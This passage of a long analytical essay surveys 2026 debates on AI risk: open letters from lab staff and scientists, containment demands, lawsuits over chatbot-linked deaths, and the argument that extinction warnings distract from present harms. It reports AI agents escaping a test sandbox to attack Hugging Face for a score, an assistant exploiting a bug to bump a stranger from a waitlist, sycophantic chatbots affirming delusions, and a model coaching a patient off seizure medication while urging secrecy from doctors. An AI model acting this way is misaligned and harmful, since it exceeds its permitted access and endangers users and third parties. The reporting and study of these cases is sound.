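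In 2023 nobody who warned about losing control of AI could cite a case of agents attacking an outside company without a human telling them to, so Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan could call the fear speculative. After July 2026 most people in the dispute accepted that this had happened, and they argued about what it meant. The breach is poor evidence that AI could kill everyone, because the agents were trying to get a test score and a properly sealed sandbox might have held them. It is better evidence against LeCun's 2023 assurance, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* reported that OpenAI employees had warned management weeks earlier about dangerous behaviour by its agents, and that management carried on to avoid delaying its commercial plans.

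### A letter that sceptics could sign

Employees of frontier companies released *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz was delighted, and in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he called it the most important open letter in years. He also explained why so many people could sign it. The employees asked for tools to slow AI development later, so signatories did not have to believe that the time to slow down had come. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause", the word earlier campaigners had used. They also described a risk that systems would outrun human understanding and control, without saying that this could end in extinction. Mowshowitz would have liked them to be more explicit about extinction, but he thought they had said about as much as they could without losing signatories.

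Ball's signature is the best evidence that the wording worked. Nine months after he criticised the superintelligence statement, he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed. He said he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. This fits his earlier complaint that nobody could say how a ban would work, because these employees wanted someone to find out how to carry out a slowdown.

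Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expressed widely different concerns in the comments published beside their names. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that he had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and that the recent pace had still shocked him. Laura Weidinger, also at Google, objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wanted time to study how people use advanced systems together, a concern that has little to do with machines escaping control. John Schulman hoped that the laboratories would begin designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved.

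OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but in different tones. Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement and welcomed the agreement across the field. OpenAI said that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, which commits the company to very little now.

By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduced. The count used rough employee numbers from LinkedIn. About 96% of the people in it had not signed by then. Some may have disagreed and others may not have seen the letter, so the rates can't show what most employees think. The senior signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, are more informative. Musk's AI company was conspicuously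 absent.

The employees addressed the US government but left open who should decide when to slow down and by how much. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, took up that question in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). They describe a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies use the race with China as their excuse for racing each other.

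Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, the hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only after losing faith in the others. If Landemore and Tang are right, companies and countries can slow down without a world authority forcing them, provided they can check that the others are slowing down too and have a witness all sides believe. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

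The argument that governments are in a stag hunt holds only if they value a shared slowdown above a lead over their rivals. Assurance that the others will slow down can't persuade a government that would rather win.

### "Gambling with our lives"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) introduced him as a safety researcher, which made him sound more like someone whose advice the company had ignored. In his announcement, which Zeteo quoted at length, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill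 everyone by the end of the decade. He told CNN that he was scared of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of anything the existing models could do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also posted that they agreed. Zeteo quoted nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, and mocked nearly all of them for staying quiet so long or keeping their jobs. One reader complained beneath the article that nobody had explained how AI would kill people.

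In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* had already objected to such numbers, arguing that the risk is "completely unquantifiable" and that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. The objection is sound, because nobody has a record of comparable events from which to calculate a rate, but the figures do show how worried some well-informed people are. Neither the figures nor the lack of a reliable one can establish how worried everyone else should be.

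Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for slowing the pace at which models improve and promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. He also wanted democratic coordination on shared safety limits and, beyond that, coordination between countries. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, and Musk replied "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang were not satisfied, because evaluators who are engaged by a company and judge it by its own thresholds can't reassure its rivals.

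This time Amodei and Altman both proposed a measure that outsiders could check, whereas the one-sentence statement they signed in 2023 contained no proposal. But their agreement also revived the suspicion that the warnings help the companies that issue them.

President Trump rejected calls for stronger guardrails. IBTimes UK's *Steve Bannon Joins Bernie Sanders at 'Pro-Human' AI Summit* (2026) contrasted this with a Washington event where Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Sanders, a left-wing senator, were due to argue for regulation together. Trump also said that the predicted deaths "won't happen" and that the country that wins the AI race will hold a major advantage. This is a difficulty for Landemore and Tang, since he seems to prefer speed.

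Later in September his administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from six companies, with no formal means of enforcing them. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who has long campaigned against addictive technology, thought the White House was getting poor information. In The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), he compared the signs of AI acting on its own to the intelligence warnings before the 11 September 2001 attacks.

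### Replies to the September warnings

Timnit Gebru repeated her 2023 objection within days of Coxon's resignation. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) summarises it as a warning that stories of extinction can distract people from present harms and from human accountability. Thomas Dekeyser, a lecturer at the University of Southampton who has written a history of people refusing machines, developed the point about accountability on NPR. He said that when an agent goes rogue, the company has created the conditions for it, yet the public conversation is about the agent. He preferred to discuss data centres that leave people with higher bills or without clean water.

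An essayist in the British magazine *Prospect* was dismayed that interviewers had so seldom asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The essay quoted Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", by which she meant that journalists listen in awe to anyone from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and confine critics to a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London feared that if laws were built around "a future fantasy", governments would give up the hard work of governing the technology they have. The essayist agreed that AI poses real risks, and listed many, from stolen intellectual property to sabotage of essential internet services, but argued that none of these requires machines powerful enough to replace humanity.

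The essayist says the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger is about framing, not probabilities, which is only partly convincing. Someone who trains models has no special knowledge of how societies respond to danger, and Bender is right that reporters should talk to people who do. But the fact that the wrong people are describing the danger does not show that it is small. The essayist also calls artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at any mental task, a scientifically meaningless grab-bag of abilities. That may be so, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to meet any definition of general intelligence to do it.

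The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, and they say they are not experts on AI. They see little evidence that the agents in the breach acted of their own volition, but they think this hardly matters, because software can do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals without being conscious or even autonomous. They therefore want to drop extinction as the standard. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which set aside nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. By that standard, a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count as an extinction risk, which they think makes the standard a poor guide to policy.

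This is a persuasive argument for giving catastrophic risks more attention, and many in the AI safety community would accept it. The writers go further and call misalignment, the failure of a model to do what people intend, an incoherent idea. They complain that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack. Researchers usually call the first case misuse and only the second misalignment, which removes much of the incoherence.

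They also say that every high-profile incident happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale. The Indian Express described one small case outside a laboratory. When an Australian user asked an assistant running on Claude to get a place in a gym class, the assistant exploited a software bug and removed another person from the waiting list. The incident was not dangerous, but it suggests that the behaviour is not confined to extreme tests.

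### The scientists' containment letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, released on 13 October, was about things that had already happened that year, whereas Coxon had warned the public about something that might happen within ten years. Boursorama's *IA* counted about 225 signatories from 21 countries in an early report, and *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) gave about 400 from 34 countries the same day. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed earlier warnings, and specialists in other fields, such as Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of a widely used encryption method, and Carmela Troncoso, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy.

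Their demands were unusually specific. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes them in full:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt high-assurance containment at once, and should begin by air gapping those models, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving models more access than an air gap allows, and to keep a record of containment failures.
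- Organisations must report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories treat the air gap as a starting point. They accept that a model may need a connection to do useful work, but InfoCom notes that they want developers to weigh each permission against the difficulty of predicting how the model will use it. They asked for both more alignment research and stronger barriers, so their case does not depend on whether the fault lay in the models or in the sandboxes.

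The scientists also blamed the companies. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the phrase "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) translated this more harshly, as an accusation of negligence. Toby Walsh, a signatory and AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that basic steps such as disconnecting the test environment would have prevented some of the breaches. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported that he compared the proposed register to the study of air accidents, which lets a whole industry learn from one crash. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same laws.

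The companies had been emphasising a different remedy. OpenAI's earlier open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned that AI-enabled attacks would soon become more common and urged hospitals, water utilities and others to strengthen their defences while there was time. Both measures would help, but the companies' remedy leaves most of the work to potential victims, whereas the scientists assigned it to the developers whose models had got out.

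LeCun, the best-known critic of extinction warnings to respond, did not sign. He attributed the incidents to engineering, not existential risk. The signatories had also blamed poor security practice, and their demands did not depend on the claim about existential risk that he disputed.

LeCun's position had also changed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes how he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. A year later he was arguing about what had caused the incidents. He seems to have treated the letter less as a fantasy than as a mistake about the cause, though his change of emphasis can't show how other critics of extinction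 warnings received it.

Politicians were less enthusiastic. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already talked with his counterparts in other rich democracies about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models, but it was only an idea, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*.

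### Which objections from 2023 returned

Critics repeated the distraction claim almost word for word. Any critic of the pause letter could have written Stilgoe's "future fantasy", and Dekeyser's worry about "speculative" risks repeats Kapoor and Narayanan. Gebru added a new point later in the autumn. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she told CNN that talk of rivalry between countries, like talk of future autonomous machines, was drawing attention away from discrimination and concentrated power. She feared that the public would lose its say once AI became a matter of national security.

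Meanwhile, some people who wanted a slowdown had begun to cite harms to users as a reason for one. In September Prince Harry, who had signed the superintelligence statement, called chatbots the "ultimate sycophant" at a conference in New York and urged a slowdown to protect children. Scripps News' *Prince Harry calls AI the ‘ultimate sycophant,’ urging slowdown to protect kids* reports that he cited a lawsuit over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

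Another complaint from 2023 was that company heads would shut down their data centres if they believed in the danger. Seth Lazar and his colleagues had made this argument politely, and Zeteo made a ruder version of it. The argument is harder to dismiss now that employees have put numbers on the danger they fear and stayed in their jobs. But Mowshowitz wrote that, by Altman's account, OpenAI had at least partly halted work after the breach to deal with its problems. No company had done that in 2023.

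The claim that the danger is imaginary changed most. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, still thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. But in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames real damage on "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence" and wants the laboratories to act more responsibly. He can therefore support some of the same restraints as Coxon, even though he rejects nearly all of Coxon's beliefs about the future.

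Margaret Mitchell made a practical objection to the pause letter, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The objection applies equally to the superintelligence statement, and Ball raised a version of it. It applies much less to the containment letter, because although people may disagree over which models can carry out cyberattacks, an inspector can find out whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

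## What harms to users do critics want addressed, and how have they been pursued?

Most of the harms critics raised in response to the 2023 letters, such as exploited labour, stolen data and discrimination, did not come from people's conversations with chatbots. ChatGPT was only four months old when the pause letter came out.

By late 2025 critics were emphasising different harms. That December, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories sent an open letter to 13 AI companies, listing suicides, a murder-suicide, hospital admissions for psychosis and sexual conversations with children (Attorneys General, 2025). They mentioned bias once, in the eleventh of 16 demands, and did not mention artists' rights or the wages of content moderators. Gebru and others still campaign against discrimination, but much of the pressure on AI companies now comes from bereaved parents, their lawyers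 and state officials, who can take a company to court.

### Suicide and self-harm

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the best-known case. In October 2024 she sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. She alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, quotes a chat log in which the boy expressed doubt about his plan and the chatbot replied that this was not a good reason to hold back.

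Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. All the defendants agreed to settle, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 cited by Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not include the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement is weak evidence either way.

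Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They produced chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denied the allegations and said that, to the extent that anything had caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In November 2026 the newspaper listed the case among the lawsuits OpenAI still faced and reported no ruling.

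In October 2025, after Adam's death, OpenAI published an estimate of how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. This will make it harder for the company to argue in later cases that such a death was unforeseeable.

### How many users show signs of distress

The best available estimates of the extent of the problem are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users, the total reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

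| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These are people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. The total includes people who were suicidal before opening the app and people who felt better after the conversation. Some people appear in more than one row.

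The counts are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The system also misses people, so the true number could be higher. Only OpenAI holds the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the count, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

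### Delusions and medical advice

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawyers suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say they suffered psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT, can testify about their own state of mind, unlike Soelberg. They sued in October 2026, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

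The attorneys general blame part of this problem on how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they like. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree when it should not, which researchers call sycophancy. This is usually harmless, but it can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. The attorneys general quote one chatbot as replying, "No, I'm not roleplaying—and you're not hallucinating this". They also cite OpenAI, which acknowledged in May 2025 that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

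The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, is unusually well documented because there are medical records as well as chat logs. Wan had severe epilepsy. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, because she had job interviews coming up and worried that it was affecting her speech. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, the model she used, drew up a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her neurologist told the *New York Times* that he would not have considered reducing the drug, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

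Wan's parents sued on 27 October 2026, and no court has ruled. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it no longer offers GPT-4o. It had removed the model from the consumer app the day after she died.

The family's lawyers base part of their case on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The lawyers argue that the company therefore knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Any of them could receive bad advice, but the figure doesn't measure how many do.

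### Sexual conversations with children

The strongest evidence about sexual conversations is Meta's own policy, because chat logs alone could not have shown that anyone at the company approved them. Meta's internal documents show that it allowed its chatbots to flirt with children and act out romances with them, even with eight-year-olds, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). The attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, argued that approving such behaviour in advance is different from having an algorithm go wrong, which a company can fix. Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment from 404 Media (2025).

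Neither the documents nor the letters show how often such conversations happen. The attorneys general cite a finding that 72% of teenagers have interacted with a chatbot, which again measures only exposure to chatbots. Many of their worst examples, including a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old and trying to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex, come from a report on Character.AI by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action. The attorneys general refer to "child-registered accounts", which an adult tester can register. The examples are therefore good evidence of what the product would say to a child, but not of how many children have heard it.

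Campaigners also want companies to stop AI tools from producing sexual images of children. This harm is already happening, but the children in the images are often not users of the tools.

### Violence planned with a chatbot

Violence also usually harms people other than the user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren, and the authorities say she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack for months. This case is the best documented because OpenAI has confirmed part of it. The company had closed her account months earlier, but its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and did not call the police. After the shooting it found that she had opened a second account. According to WSOC-TV, OpenAI told Canadian lawmakers that its new rules would have required it to refer the first account to the police, and that it was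 improving its detection of people who evade bans.

Other allegations are harder to assess. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for his wife to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence, the Hindustan Times reported.

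On 3 December 2026, 21 local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about gun violence. They wanted chatbots to switch into a crisis mode that users can't undo by claiming to be role-playing, and wanted people to review conversations that combine firearms with violent or suicidal intent. They called the use of chatbots in shootings a "growing threat", but the three cases they cited are too few to show growth.

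### What a chat log can establish

A chat log can show what a user typed, what the system replied and when. Company records can show what staff knew, as in British Columbia. These records may be enough to prove that a safeguard failed. But plaintiffs choose the excerpts in a complaint, and a few messages from months of conversation can be misleading.

Showing that a chatbot caused a death requires working out what would have happened without it. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months, and that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. But a teenager may also ask a chatbot about death because he is already in distress, in which case the conversations are partly a symptom. The family says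 police investigators identified the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such a finding would strengthen the case considerably, but this account of it comes from the family.

Causation may be easier to show in Wan's case. According to her parents' complaint, the level of her seizure drug in her blood was about a fifth of the usual minimum. Doctors understand why stopping such a drug is dangerous, but the court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped taking it anyway.

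Plaintiffs in a civil case generally need to show only that their account is more likely true than not, so they can win with evidence that would not satisfy a researcher. To learn whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use them. Neither the lawsuits nor OpenAI's percentages include that comparison.

### Changes to the products

OpenAI published its estimates along with an update to ChatGPT. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians, and it estimated that the new version of GPT-5 gave undesirable answers in these sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. It also added reminders to take breaks, expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

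In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version followed OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time. The previous version, which OpenAI had been offering to the public, followed them 27% of the time. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version scored 91% and the previous one 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new mental health test around cases its models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

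OpenAI designed these tests itself, and the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The update is probably an improvement, but the company measured the quality of answers rather than deaths or hospital admissions, so these figures don't show how many people it has protected.

Character.AI went further in 2025 and stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. State officials considered its restrictions incomplete and worried that a future owner could reverse them because the company had adopted them voluntarily.

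### Letters from people who can sue

The attorneys general had first written to the companies in August 2025, after the revelations about Meta. Skrmetti led a group of 44 from both parties. They wrote that the companies had "a legal obligation" to children as consumers, as quoted in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. They admitted that governments had been too slow to deal with social media and warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

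In a more detailed letter to the same 13 companies in December, the signatories asked for a permanent warning on the chat screen, recalls of products that companies can't make safe, and safety decisions to be kept separate from revenue decisions. They also wanted independent audits, which the pause letter's signatories had requested in 2023, and protection for staff who raise concerns, the main demand of the "Right to Warn" letter.

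| | Pause letter and Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Attorneys general letters (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All AI laboratories; the Statement has no addressee | 13 named companies |
| Evidence | Research and expert judgement; the Statement cites none | News reports, chat excerpts, court papers and Meta's internal documents |
| Victims | None, since the catastrophe has not happened | Real people, identified in December by age and state |
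| Legal threat | None from the signatories | Consumer-protection, product-liability, child-privacy and criminal law |
| Deadline | Immediate pause; the Statement has none | 16 January 2026, in the December letter |
| Result | No frontier company announced a pause | Nine states sued OpenAI in 2026, six of them December signatories |

Attorneys general can investigate and sue companies themselves, while the scientists and executives who signed the 2023 letters had to persuade others to act. But the attorneys general's December letter is unclear about what it covers, much as Margaret Mitchell found the pause letter's threshold unclear. It defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, including replies that make a chatbot seem human, so a wrong date in a history answer would count. The letter calls for companies to notify every user exposed to a potentially harmful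 delusional output, but a company would struggle to decide which outputs were potentially harmful.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out that California's attorney general did not sign the letter, even though 11 of the 13 companies had Californian addresses on it, and that Texas's did not sign either.

In September 2026 California did join another letter, in which the attorneys general of 23 states asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They cited the Hugging Face breach and warned of threats to the financial system and critical infrastructure. This letter is closer to the warnings of catastrophe than to the letters of 2025, because its signatories asked someone else to act against a danger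 that was still mostly in the future.

### The states go to court

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits, alleging that the company had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect young users. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the states have not proved their allegations in court, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Five of the eight had signed the December letter, so they were presumably dissatisfied with what OpenAI had done since.

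Besides addressing harm to users, these states want to restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. One complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, mentions both "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Its most sensitive asset was its users' private conversations, some with people who had confided suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Forty attorneys general soon asked the court to protect users in any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They set nine conditions, but the company's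 draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

States filed a formal objection on 20 November. They said the platform had more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million whose holders gave an age under 18. They also complained that the contract would not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

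On 2 December the company chose a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs, to buy the app, and promised that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. That protects children who lied about their age only if Character.AI has identified them as minors. The company says adults' chats must move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. A Delaware judge was due to consider the sale at a hearing starting on 7 December.

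## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Bereaved parents and state officials took AI companies to court in the same years that warnings of extinction multiplied. The warnings plainly didn't stop people from acting on present harms, but they could have slowed them down or left them with less money and publicity. The distraction claim has four steps:

1. People and institutions can attend to only a limited number of problems.
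2. Warnings of extinction take up a growing share of the attention that AI gets.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.
4. People exposed to those harms get less protection as a result.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, which is the basis of a 2023 essay by Lajoie, Sridhar and colleagues. But the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Readers of a story about extinction might otherwise have read about football or taxes, and some of them may then ask what else is wrong with AI. The fourth step also needs evidence. Social media had years of bad press before governments did much about it, as the attorneys general admitted in 2025.

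### Shares and totals

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways the competition could work. If the total attention people give to the social consequences of AI is fixed, any attention the AI safety community gains is lost to the AI ethics community. But warnings from one community could also persuade people that the whole subject matters. Total attention would then grow, and the other community would end up better off if it received enough of the increase. Häggström thinks only evidence can decide between the two.

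Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about the dangers of AI in one year and 200 the next, while the share about extinction rises from 10% to 20%. Stories about other dangers would increase from 90 to 160, but their share would fall from 90% to 80%. People could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms.

| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
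|---|---|---|
| All stories | 100 | 200 |
| Stories about extinction | 10 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| All other stories | 90 (90%) | 160 (80%) |

People who make the distraction claim cite the fall in present harms' share of coverage from 90% to 80%, while their opponents cite the rise from 90 stories to 160. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the effect of the warnings, which depends on what newspapers would have published without them. If a new product such as ChatGPT would have doubled total coverage anyway, and extinction had kept its 10% share, newspapers would have published 180 stories about present harms, so the warnings reduced that number by 20. If the warnings caused all the growth, newspapers would have published only 90 such stories without them, so the warnings added 70.

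### A reconstruction from the press

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim from what critics have written in newspapers, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
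- It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

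Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, increased nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction, since it could have both attracted the investors and frightened the scientists. AI executives are also prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues infer that AI executives owe their influence to money and position, and would have it whatever they said about extinction.

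They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about discrimination may want a developer to remove prejudice and abuse from its training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think this achieves little. A developer with a small safety team has to decide which of them to satisfy.

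Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". This is a fair verdict on critics who assert the claim without evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. On investment and executives, Swoboda and colleagues mainly offer other explanations that they find more plausible. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The claim could also be true of only some kinds of attention, so it helps to look separately at what individuals worry about, what the press covers, who gets grants, and what companies and governments work on.

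### What individuals worry about

The best evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

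The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of comparisons they made.

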